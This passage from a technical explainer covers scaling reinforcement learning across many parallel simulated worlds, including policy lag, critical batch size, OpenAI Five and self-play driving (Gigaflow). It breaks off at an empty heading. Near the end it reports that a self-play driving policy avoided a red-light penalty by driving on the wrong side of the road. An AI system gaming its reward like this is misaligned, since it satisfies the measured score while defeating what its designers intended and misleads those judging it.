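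Machines that differ can teach one another as people do, through distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. In an earlier paper, *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), Hinton judges distillation less effective than sharing weights but says that it works quite well. One advantage over copying weights is that the networks' inputs can differ in structure.

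### Waiting for the slowest world

In synchronous training, the learner updates only after every actor has sent its data, and the actors wait for the new weights before they continue. The data therefore always come from the current policy, but each round lasts until the slowest simulation finishes.

The wait for the slowest world grows as worlds are added. Suppose a step normally takes 10 milliseconds, but one time in a hundred the world has to restart and the step takes 100. A world running alone averages 10.9 milliseconds per step. If 48 worlds wait for one another after every step, the chance that at least one is restarting is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38%, and the average step takes 44 milliseconds.

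Espeholt and colleagues measured this on a machine with 48 CPUs and one GPU. A system that synchronised after every step processed 13,000 frames a second on one task, but only 5,500 on another where episodes varied in length and restarts were slow. IMPALA, whose actors don't wait, processed 21,000 and 24,000 respectively. Synchronising once per rollout instead of once per step recovered much of the loss, reaching 17,500 frames a second on the second task even without the GPU. Simulators that advance all their worlds with a single GPU command largely avoid the problem during the physics calculation. The actors and the learner may still have to wait for each other, as they did when Jia and colleagues ran standard PPO on separate chips.

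In asynchronous training, actors send rollouts as they finish them, and the learner updates on whatever has arrived. This keeps the hardware busy, but the learner has usually updated the policy between when an actor fetches its weights and when the learner uses the resulting rollout. The number of updates in between is the policy lag. Slow transfers increase it, since an actor waiting 14 minutes for new weights may keep acting on old ones in the meantime.

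### Correcting for policy lag

The learner wants to know how to improve the current policy, and for that it needs to know what tends to happen when the current policy acts. An old rollout contains the choices of an older policy. If the old policy jumped half the time in some situation and the new one would jump a quarter of the time, jumps are twice as common in the data as they should be. The learner can correct for this by weighting each recorded action by a ratio:

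ratio = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Here the ratio is 0.25 / 0.5, so each jump counts half. This is why IMPALA's actors record the probabilities along with the actions.

For a sequence of actions, the ratios multiply, and the product can become huge. Twenty steps with a ratio of 1.5 each give a weight of about 3,300, so one unusual rollout could drown out the rest of the batch. Espeholt and colleagues therefore limit the ratio, in a method they call V-trace. If V is the critic's prediction of the return, s a situation, s′ the next one and r the reward in between, the critic learns to predict this target:

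target(s) = V(s) + ρ × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + γ × c × [target(s′) − V(s′)]

Both ρ and c are the ratio for the action at that step, capped at 1 in the paper's experiments. The first bracket is the amount by which the step turned out better than the critic predicted. The second carries back corrections from later steps, which shrink at each action that the new policy would take less often than the old one. Without lag, all the ratios are 1, and the target is the sum of discounted rewards in the rollout plus the critic's estimate for what comes after it. The learner also multiplies each step's contribution to the policy's gradient by ρ.

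The cut-off has a price, because the critic ends up predicting the return of a policy somewhere between the old one and the new one. Cut-offs of 10 and 100 would reduce this error, but 1 worked best. (PPO uses the same ratio, and its 20% limit applies to how far the ratio may move from 1.)

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with no correction on five tasks. They also ran both versions with half of each batch drawn at random from stored rollouts, which makes the lag much longer. These are average final scores, taken over the three best settings of each method:

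| Task | No correction | V-trace | No correction, half stored data | V-trace, half stored data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water maze | 40.3 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 | 32.9 | 21.1 | 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 | 31.3 | 2.8 | 34.5 |
| Finding a goal | 94.9 | 229.2 | 85.0 | 250.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 16.1 | 43.8 | 11.2 | 46.9 |

Using stored data raised every score with the correction but lowered every score without it. When the lag was short, a simpler version that corrected only the policy and not the critic did about as well as V-trace, and better on two tasks.

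### Learning from old data many times

Some methods can use data of almost any age. Q-learning trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in situation s and following the current policy from then on. Its target for a recorded step is

r + γ × Q(s′, action the current policy would choose in s′)

The learner takes only the reward and the next situation from the record, and both are valid whichever policy chose the action. It can therefore store old steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times.

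Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Q-Learning*, adapted this to GPU simulators with up to 16,384 worlds on one workstation. They run three processes at once. The first acts in the worlds, the second trains Q, and the third trains the policy to choose actions for which Q is high. Each process keeps its own copy of the networks it needs and refreshes it periodically. They found that the processes can't all run at full speed, because on a shared GPU the simulation takes computing power that the learning needs. By default, they allow eight updates of Q for every step in the worlds, and one update of the policy for every two of Q. A process that gets ahead has to wait.

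A replay buffer of five million steps was enough even for the largest runs, though it held only about 305 steps per world. It wasn't obvious that a buffer would still help with so many worlds, because 10,000 of them overwrite a buffer of a million steps, a common size, after 100 steps each, so nothing in it is very old. Li and colleagues suspect that the variety across many worlds makes up for the short history.

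They also used the worlds to avoid tuning how much the robot explores. It explores by adding random noise to its actions, and the right amount of noise differs between tasks and stages of training. So they gave each world a different amount, evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.8. The robot learned at least as fast this way as with any of the four fixed amounts they tried.

Parallel Q-Learning was the fastest method on five of six standard robot tasks. On a harder task, turning hundreds of different objects with a robot hand, it reached 70% success in about 200 minutes, roughly three times as fast as PPO. It also needed fewer worlds. When Li and colleagues reduced the number of worlds for a simulated human-like hand, PPO got much worse, while Parallel Q-Learning held up until there were only 256. Together with the results of Seo and colleagues, these findings are fairly good evidence for reusing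 data when simulation takes up much of the training time.

### Staggered starts

Parallel worlds that run in step can produce batches with very little variety. The humanoid that Huang and colleagues taught to stand practises for one second in each world between rounds of updates, and its episodes last ten seconds. If all 4,096 worlds started together, the first batch would contain only the robots' first second on the floor, and the tenth would contain only their final second. Every world would then restart, and the next batch would again cover only the first second.

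Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that this cycle harms training because the network partly forgets what it learned in the early part of an episode before that part comes round again. If a rollout lasts K steps and an episode lasts H, they divide the worlds into about H/K groups before training and run them forward by 0, K, 2K and so on up to H − K steps, using random actions or the untrained policy. Every training batch then contains all stages of the task, and the learning algorithm doesn't need to change.

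To see when this matters, they built a toy task consisting of a chain of levels, each with one correct action. PPO got worse as episodes became longer relative to rollouts when all worlds started together, but it performed well at every length when the starts were staggered. Starting episodes at random levels helped the synchronised version only a little. The synchronised version did best when it had to master each level before moving on, presumably because the task then imposed a sensible order of learning.

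On simulated robot tasks, staggering improved final performance, shortened training and let PPO benefit more from extra worlds. Some simulators' code already included a version of it, though the accompanying papers rarely mentioned this. Worlds also drift out of sync on their own when robots fall and restart early, but Bharthulwar and colleagues consider this too slow to rely on. Asynchronous actors may produce more varied batches, which Espeholt and colleagues suggest is one reason IMPALA sometimes beat synchronous training on final score as well as speed.

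### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five combined most of these parts on a scale that was new at the time. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the policy. All five heroes on a team used copies of the same network, and the policy learned by self-play against current and earlier versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, though in a version limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting those that its opponents abandoned.

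Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the machinery. CPUs ran the games, and a separate pool of GPUs ran the policy for them. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, a game's data went to the learner without waiting for the game to end. The learner consisted of up to 1,536 GPUs, each of which calculated a gradient from 120 samples of 16 steps. After averaging, one update therefore used

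1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 steps

This number is the batch size, the amount of data used in each update. After every 32 updates, the learner published new weights for the actors to fetch.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Small test runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs calculating gradients | 480–1,536 | 512 | 64 |
| GPUs running the policy | 500–1,440 | 512 | 64 |
| CPUs running games | 80,000–172,800 | 51,200 | 6,400 |
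| Batch size, in steps | 983,040–3,145,728 | 983,040 | 122,880 |

"Rerun" was a second training run, started from scratch with the final settings. The updates, running the policy in the games, and the CPUs for the games each accounted for about 30% of the cost.

The games ran at about half of real speed, so k was 0.5. Berner and colleagues chose this speed because it let each machine run slightly more than twice as many games. In June 2018, OpenAI reported 180 years of play per day (900 if each hero is counted separately) on 128,000 CPU cores, which is an experience rate of about 65,700. If k was already 0.5 by then, about 131,000 games were running at once, or roughly one per core.

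The GPUs exchanged far less data than they learned from. The observations in one batch came to about 38 GB at that time, whereas the weights took up 58 MB, as did each gradient that the GPUs had to average. Most of the exchange took place while the GPUs were calculating, so it added little time.

By April 2019 the total was about 45,000 years over ten months. OpenAI gives the average as 250 years a day, which counts only the 180 days on which the system was training, out of about 296. Restarts and returns to earlier versions account for the other days. Over the whole project, u, the fraction of the time spent practicing, was therefore about 0.6.

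Berner and colleagues also measured how lag, reuse and batch size affect learning. They used the small test runs, which covered about the first week of training, and counted how many versions of the weights it took to reach a given skill level. They could run each variation only once, so the numbers are rough.

Old data did more harm than Berner and colleagues had expected. Early in the project, actors played whole games before sending any data, so the data could be hours old and thousands of updates behind. The resulting gradients were often useless or destructive. In the test runs, an extra lag of about eight versions, or some 250 updates, slowed learning significantly, although that is only a few minutes in a project of many months. The final system kept the lag between zero and one version. The researchers suggested that methods more tolerant of old data might do better.

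Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the policy from becoming competent. But the reuse came from cutting the number of actors, so the learner also saw fewer different games, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The result also doesn't hold for every use of PPO, since Huang and colleagues went through each batch five times and still trained a robot to stand up. Still, it suggests that a learner short of data may gain a good deal from more actors, which in this case mainly required CPUs, the cheaper part to add.

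Larger batches sped up training, but less than proportionally. With eight times the batch size, and eight times the machines to fill it, the policy reached the same skill 2.5 times as fast, using about 3.2 times as much computing. Rerun took two months with the larger batch, and Berner and colleagues estimate that it would have taken five or more with the smaller one. They did not retune the other settings for each batch size, which may have held the large batches back. The speedup also grew as the policy improved, so the early test runs may understate the benefit of large batches later in training. The critical batch size, beyond which more data per update saves few updates, may be higher at that stage.

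## Why adding copies eventually stops speeding up learning

OpenAI Five learned only 2.5 times as fast when its batch size and the number of machines filling the batches grew eightfold. Most of that shortfall would remain even with better engineering, because more data stops improving a gradient past a certain point and updates have to be made one after another. Extra copies can still be useful after that point because they can raise the skill level at which learning stalls.

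### Noise in the gradient

The exact gradient is an average over everything that could happen under the current policy. A learner can only estimate it, because a batch contains a small part of those possibilities. If a batch happens to include several lucky recoveries from a bad move, the update makes that move more likely. Another batch gathered with the same weights would have given a different gradient, and this variation is called gradient noise.

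Averaging over more steps reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, much as a larger sample makes an opinion poll more accurate. If the gradient from a single step has variance σ², the mean over B independent steps has variance σ²/B. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times the data. In practice the steps are not independent, because two consecutive steps of one robot are 0.02 seconds apart and nearly identical. A million steps therefore contain less information than a million unrelated samples.

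McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a less noisy gradient helps. The calculation is easiest to follow for a network with a single weight. Let g be the exact gradient, h the rate at which the gradient shrinks as the weight moves uphill, and α the factor that scales each update (papers call it the learning rate). One update then raises the score on average by

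gain = αg² − ½α²h(g² + σ²/B)

The first term is progress. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best choice of α, the gain is

best gain = (g²/2h) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = σ²/g²

The noise scale, B_noise, is the batch size at which the variance of the gradient estimate equals the square of the true gradient. Doubling a batch much smaller than this nearly doubles the gain from an update. Once batches are much larger, any two would give almost the same gradient, so doubling their size adds almost nothing.

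### The critical batch size

McCandlish and colleagues then added up the gains over a whole training run. To reach a given level of performance, a learner needs S updates and E steps of experience:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of updates training would need if the gradients had no noise. E_min is the least experience training would need, using very small batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run.

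Suppose a task has an S_min of 10,000 updates and a B_crit of 100,000 steps, so that E_min is a billion steps:

| Batch size | Updates needed | Experience needed, in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 (a tenth of critical) | 110,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 100,000 (critical) | 20,000 | 2 billion |
| 1,000,000 (ten times critical) | 11,000 | 11 billion |
| 10,000,000 (a hundred times critical) | 10,100 | 101 billion |

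If there are always enough machines to fill and process a batch in the same time, training time is proportional to the number of updates. Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size then requires ten times as many machines, makes training 5.5 times as fast, and uses 1.8 times as much experience. Another tenfold increase makes training only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much experience. A third tenfold increase reduces training time by 8%.

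OpenAI Five's 2.5-fold gain fits these formulas if the critical batch size early in its training was about 270,000 steps, roughly 2.2 times the smaller batch.

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on image recognition, text prediction, seven Atari games and Dota 2, using a range of batch sizes and tuning α separately for each. The trade-off between updates and data mostly fit the formulas well. The critical batch size, averaged over a run, was 400 to 8,000 frames for the Atari games. It was about 3 million for a version of Dota with one player on each side. For the full game, they could only estimate that it exceeded 8 million.

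The noise scale also grew during training, starting from about 50,000 in the one-a-side version of Dota. This happens because, in the formula, g shrinks as a policy approaches the best it can do, while σ² stays about the same. McCandlish and colleagues also expected more noise in tasks with long episodes, rare rewards or very varied situations.

Harder tasks can therefore make use of more copies. Dota's noise scale was about a thousand times that of Atari games, but learning it took far fewer than a thousand times as many updates. McCandlish and colleagues suggested that much of the extra computation needed for more capable systems might be done in parallel.

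The noise scale is only a rough guide to the critical batch size. The two can differ by a factor of ten, as they did for one-on-one Dota, where the noise scale was 300,000. The theory also optimizes one update at a time, which may not give the best result over a whole training run.

### Updates and episodes in sequence

Even noiseless gradients leave S_min updates to make, and each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If a synchronous learner gathers T simulated seconds from every world before each round of updates, then

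training time = number of rounds × (T/k + time for the updates)

Adding worlds (increasing N) can reduce the number of rounds, up to a limit set by the noise, but only a higher k shortens the practice within a round.

This matters most for long attempts. Suppose an attempt takes ten simulated hours, the program learns only at the end whether it succeeded, and the policy needs 100 rounds of improvement. In real time, training would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Running a thousand worlds at once would provide a thousand results per round instead of one, but each round would still take ten hours. A simulator that ran ten times as fast would cut training to about four days. A critic or asynchronous actors can also ease the problem.

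Language models have the same restriction when they write. They produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model cannot calculate a token until it has the previous one. Writing many answers side by side uses the hardware better, but it does not make a single long answer finish sooner. In one of the paper's tests, gathering four times as many answers on the same machines took only 1.74 times as long.

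The largest training runs face a limit of this kind even without any episodes. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled runs in which a network learns from a fixed collection of data. Each batch has to wait for the previous one, and each layer of the network has to wait for the layer before it. Signals take time to travel within and between chips, so these waits limit how many batches a three-month run can process. They calculated that, with 2024 hardware, such a run would start to use its chips less efficiently above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations and could not exceed about 10³¹, a limit they call a "latency wall". Larger batches, networks with fewer but wider layers, and faster connections would raise the limit. The calculation is theoretical, since testing it would take millions of GPUs. Learning by trial and error adds the wait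 for rollouts, so it would presumably reach its limit with fewer operations.

### A million worlds

The critical batch size concerns how long a run takes to reach a given level. But many reinforcement-learning runs stop improving well below the best possible score, however long they continue. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that noise can cause this too, and that adding worlds can fix it.

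Beukman and colleagues treat each round of PPO, from gathering rollouts to the last update on them, as one large move of the policy. The length of the move depends mainly on how strongly the algorithm holds the policy near an earlier version of itself and how many times it goes through the data. The noise in the move depends on how well the rollouts represent what the policy would experience in general. If the moves are too long for the noise, the policy jumps back and forth around a good solution without settling on it.

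They tested this idea on 512 randomly generated two-dimensional robots that had to walk to a goal. To control the length of the policy's moves, they held it near an average of its past weights; the further back the average reached, the shorter the moves. With long moves, the policy's success rate rose quickly and then stalled. With very short moves, it was still rising when the training budget ran out. During a stall, the policy still changed a great deal from round to round, so it had not simply got stuck.

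The most convincing evidence comes from restarting stalled runs. When Beukman and colleagues shortened the moves, the policy began to improve at once and eventually matched policies that had made short moves all along. When they lengthened the moves of a better policy, it fell back to the lower level. The stalled networks could evidently still learn, so the stall was not caused by loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training.

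More worlds help by providing more data per round, which reduces the noise. They also make the policy move less for each hour of practice, since PPO limits how far it can move in one round. Beukman and colleagues measured the amount of data per unit of change in the policy. The policy stalled early if this ratio was too low and learned slowly if it was too high. The best ratio was higher for longer runs.

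Engineers can divide the extra data into more minibatches, the parts into which PPO splits each round's data, or into larger ones. Beukman and colleagues found it most reliable to keep the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and increase only the number of minibatches. They tried this on difficult robot-hand tasks, for which earlier researchers had used 24,576 worlds and minibatches of 98,304 steps. Returning to minibatches of 16,384 steps, with no other change, made PPO perform much better and brought its performance closer to that of a more complicated method.

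Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a simulator that generates two-dimensional physics puzzles at random. The policy has to learn to solve such puzzles in general, so the researchers measured its success on a fixed random sample. With the standard 2,048 worlds, the policy stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse. With 1,048,576 worlds on 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion steps and ended far ahead. The benefit was greatest for the most complex puzzles. For the simplest, 65,536 worlds seemed to be enough.

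Each world contributed 256 steps per round, so the numbers compare as follows:

| | Standard setup | A million worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worlds | 2,048 | 1,048,576 |
| Steps per round | 524,288 | 268 million |
| Updates per round | 256 | 8,192 |
| Rounds in ten billion steps | 19,073 | 37 |
| Rounds in a trillion steps | 1.9 million | 3,725 |

The larger run therefore took a fifth as many rounds to complete its trillion steps as the standard setup takes to complete ten billion, and each world ran for just under a million steps.

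Beukman and colleagues' recipe called for 16,384 minibatches, but the existing code allowed at most 8,192, and even that left the GPUs partly idle. They instead used 1,024, each 16 times the standard size, with a learning rate four times as high. Using 8,192 minibatches produced slightly more learning per step, but the difference narrowed over time and did not justify the slower training. Keeping the original 32 minibatches and making each one enormous worked much worse.

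In a run with 8,192 worlds, cutting the learning rate to a fifth avoided the stall without adding more worlds, but the run then progressed too slowly to get through enough experience in a reasonable time. Holding the policy closer to its older weights also helped. In principle, a small machine could imitate a million worlds exactly by saving up the same amount of experience before each round. The benefit comes from making careful changes to the policy based on a lot of data, which the copies can gather in an acceptable time.

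The evidence covers only a few domains, all with dense rewards, meaning the learner gets feedback at nearly every moment on whether it is doing better. When rewards are rare, a policy may stall because no copy ever succeeds, and averaging over more failures would not obviously help. Beukman and colleagues chose Kinetix partly because earlier results there left a lot of room for improvement. Their results on final performance in other simulators are preliminary.

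### Slower at first, better in the end

Diminishing returns in speed and a higher final level are compatible, as the example with one weight shows. Close to the best value of the weight, g is almost zero and the updates consist mostly of noise, so the weight jitters around the best value. If α is small and constant, the average score falls short of the maximum by about

shortfall = ασ² / 4B

The number of updates it takes to get there is roughly proportional to 1/(αh), so it does not depend on B. Using ten times as much data per update therefore cuts the shortfall to a tenth but does not reduce the number of updates needed. Cutting α to a tenth reduces the shortfall by the same amount but requires ten times as many updates.

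The formulas for the critical batch size assume a fixed target and the best α for each batch size. For a modest target, batches far larger than the critical size are wasteful. A higher target has a larger critical batch size because g is smaller there, and with a fixed α, small batches may never reach that target.

Results from language models show the same pattern. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how models improve as they practise mathematics problems with checkable answers. They described each run with a curve that separates the speed of learning from its final level:

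score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᵇ)

Here R₀ is the score at the start, A is the level that the run approaches, and C is the computing time spent so far. At C_mid the model has made half of its eventual gain, and b describes how steep the curve is. These are the values for three batch sizes:

| Answers per update | Final level, A | GPU-hours to half the gain, C_mid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
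| 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |

Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 in A, so the two smaller batches are indistinguishable, but the largest does seem to reach a higher level. It gets there slowly enough that an early comparison would have favored the wrong run. According to the fitted curves, after 5,000 GPU-hours the run with 768 answers has made 79% of its gain and the run with 2,048 only 21%. The runs with smaller batches stopped improving on separate test problems even while their scores on problems like those in training kept rising.

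Part of the slow start may come from the learning rate. Khatri and colleagues seem to have used the same one for every batch size, which in the one-weight example gives a lower shortfall but no extra speed per update. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, raised α in proportion to the square root of the batch size. They trained a 30-billion-weight model on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and noted when it reached 77% on two years of a mathematics competition. The hardware was the same every time:

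| Problems per update | Updates | Answers used | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

With batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, the model learned about equally well from each answer, and training got faster because the GPUs generated more answers per hour when they worked on many at once. With 2,048, the model needed about 1.6 times as many answers as with 128, which outweighed the better use of the hardware. The 1.6 may be too high, because checks were infrequent and the run had already reached 79.6% at the check used to calculate it. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without raising α, training took 16.9 hours instead of 9.5.

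These runs had a fixed target, so they don't show whether the larger batches would have reached a higher level. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest they might.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget of attempts between parallel practice and successive updates. They let language models make between 8 and 2,048 attempts at each problem before an update. With few attempts per problem, the models improved quickly but levelled off early, while more attempts per problem helped only with larger budgets. For problems that the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget until it reached 512. The best number was lower for problems that the model almost never solved, because most of the extra attempts went into problems that it failed every time and so learned nothing from.

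Extra copies also eventually add little if they all practise the same few problems. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, and with 512 the model began to do worse on new problems.

### Methods that reuse stored experience

Q-learning and similar methods, known as value-based, do not follow the critical-batch rule. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) searched for the best settings of three such methods on twelve simulated control tasks. The batch size that worked best had no clear relation to the critical batch size. Instead, it shrank as the learner made more updates per step of new experience, and this relation was regular enough to predict good settings for untried runs.

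Rybkin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A learner that makes many updates with large batches sees the same stored steps repeatedly. It fits them very closely, which doesn't necessarily help in the situations it will meet under its current policy. The critical-batch theory assumes fresh, independent data in every batch, so it doesn't account for this problem.

In these methods the number of worlds and the batch size can be chosen separately, because batches come from the replay buffer rather than directly from the worlds. More worlds add fresh data faster. If the learner doesn't speed up to match, it makes fewer updates per step and, by Rybkin and colleagues' rule, can use larger batches. Rybkin and colleagues also found that extra updates reduce the experience needed, but only down to a minimum for each task. More worlds can collect that minimum sooner. Only one of the twelve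 tasks used Parallel Q-Learning, so the rule is less certain to hold with thousands of worlds.

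## Learning by playing against copies of oneself

Self-play is training in which a policy's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. In a game, these copies can supply the practice problems, which get harder as the policy improves.

### The loop

For a two-player board game, one cycle goes like this:

1. The program gives both players the same policy. Each player observes the game from its own side.
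2. The copies play to the end, choosing their moves partly at random so that the games differ.
3. The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1.
4. The learner updates the policy from both players' records.
5. Both players get the new weights. Many systems also store a copy from time to time, as an opponent for later games.

A player learns most from opponents of about its own strength. If it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is 4p(1 − p). This variance roughly measures how much the player can learn about its moves from the result. It is 1 when p is one half, but only about 0.04 when the player loses 99 games out of 100. A player that always loses gets −1 whether its moves are good or bad. Two copies of the same policy are evenly matched at any level of skill, unless the rules favour one side.

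A human player has to find an opponent of the right strength who is free at the same time and improves at the same pace. A learner's copies run on its own hardware, so they are available at any hour and in any number. Each game also produces two records to learn from.

A policy trained against one fixed opponent can learn to beat that opponent and very little else. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy trained only against a standard opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost 0.7 to 14.3 against a policy trained by self-play.

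### Backgammon and chess

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM, was an early success of self-play. It began with random weights and learned only from the results of games against itself. With a plain description of the board, it reached a strong intermediate level, according to Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*. It came close to the world's best players only after Tesauro added hand-made features of the position, so part of its skill came from human knowledge. The 1993 version had played 1.5 million games, which would take a person about 205 years at 20 games a day. In 1998 the program lost to the world champion by only eight points over 100 games. Experts also adopted some of its opening moves.

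DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) needed no hand-made features. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, using its network to judge which were promising. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learned to predict both the move chosen by the search and the winner of the game, which made the next search better. Silver and colleagues (2018) give these figures in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*:

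| Game | Games of self-play | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days |

AlphaZero played its training games on about 5,000 of Google's TPU chips. In chess, it played about 1,360 games a second, or one game per chip every 3.7 seconds. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours. A board game has no physical motion to simulate, and a move takes as long as the computer needs to choose it, so k has no natural meaning here.

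### Gigaflow: a city of copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to city driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds on eight GPUs, each world with 1 to 150 road users. One policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The policy network has three million weights, and its critic has another three million.

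Every 0.3 simulated seconds, each road user chooses one of twelve ways to change its forward and sideways acceleration. It observes the road nearby, its own speed and destination, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 other road users, but not their destinations. The roads come from eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, shears and flips into 128 variants.

If all the copies drove alike, the policy would learn to cope with only one kind of driver. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore vary the reward, which has nine terms, including reaching the destination, colliding, leaving the road, braking harshly and crossing a stop line at a red light. At the start of an episode, each road user gets its own random weights for most of these terms, such as a weight between 0 and 3 for the collision penalty. Some copies then drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive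 against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, but not those of the others. After training, engineers can get a careful driver from the same network by giving it weights that favour careful driving.

The simulation also includes some bad drivers. Up to 5% of road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The learner does not train on these drivers' records, but everyone else has to avoid them.

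Most driving is uneventful and does little to improve the policy. The program therefore calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic predicted. It discards a step if the size of the advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest values. This removes about 80% of the data and raises the training speed from 530,000 to 1.2 million steps a second. The filter also improved the final policy. In shorter test runs without it, performance levelled off lower on one benchmark, and the policy failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

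### What "360,000 times faster" means

The figure of 360,000 times real time follows directly from the number of steps:

1,200,000 steps per second × 0.3 s = 360,000 s of driving per second

A full run took a trillion steps in just under ten days, equivalent to about 9,500 years and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. Four-fifths of the steps were filtered out, so the policy learned from the equivalent of roughly 1,900 years.

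The 360,000 is an experience rate, so k is that figure divided by the number of road users practising at once. The appendix gives a maximum of 5.76 million road users, but the number in each world is random, so the average should be about half that.

| Road users at once | k |
| --- | --- |
| 5.76 million (150 in every world) | 0.06 |
| 2.9 million (the average, at 75.5 per world) | 0.12 |
| 2.6 million (the number for which the policy chooses actions together) | 0.14 |

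Each simulated car therefore ran at between a sixteenth and a seventh of real speed. The average gives about 29 hours of driving for each place in the traffic over almost ten days. Updating the weights took much of that time. Even while gathering data, when the policy can make 7.4 million decisions a second for 2.6 million road users, k is only 0.85.

GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* describes a similar simulator, which covers 1,000 km per second of GPU time. Covering that distance in 50,000 seconds means driving at 72 km/h, an ordinary speed for one car. The simulator runs thousands of drivers, so the 50,000 seconds must be their combined driving time.

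### Results and the 17.5 years

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three existing benchmarks without training on any of them. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with planned hazards. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on recordings of real traffic.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, public test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
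| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The Waymax score is the researchers' own combination of progress, collisions and leaving the road. They also reviewed the collisions and found that the policy could have avoided none of the 15 in nuPlan and five of the 187 in Waymax. The policy received the positions of other vehicles as numbers, so the tests did not require it to recognise anything in a camera image. The other cars in nuPlan and Waymax start where real ones were, but a simple formula for keeping a safe distance then controls their speed. The results are therefore weaker evidence about driving among people than the scenes' real-world origin suggests.

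In a separate test, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or three million kilometres, between incidents. All 50 drivers in each world were copies set to be as careful as possible. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, used regular traffic lights, let the policy decide 15 times a second, and made each vehicle look slightly larger to the others. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. The two figures measure different things, because human drivers don't share the road only with cautious copies of themselves. The test is better evidence that the simulated traffic is stable than that the policy is safer than a person.

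A smaller project got much worse results with a similar method. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, each with a tenth as many weights as Gigaflow and a single GPU. The policies scored 29 and 30 on the public CARLA routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. One had 57 years of practice and the other 630, so experience alone doesn't explain the results. The training maps and some of the rewards also differed from Gigaflow's. One policy sometimes avoided the red-light penalty by driving past on the wrong side of the road, because the stop line covered only its own lane.

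### Gigapixel and TerraZero

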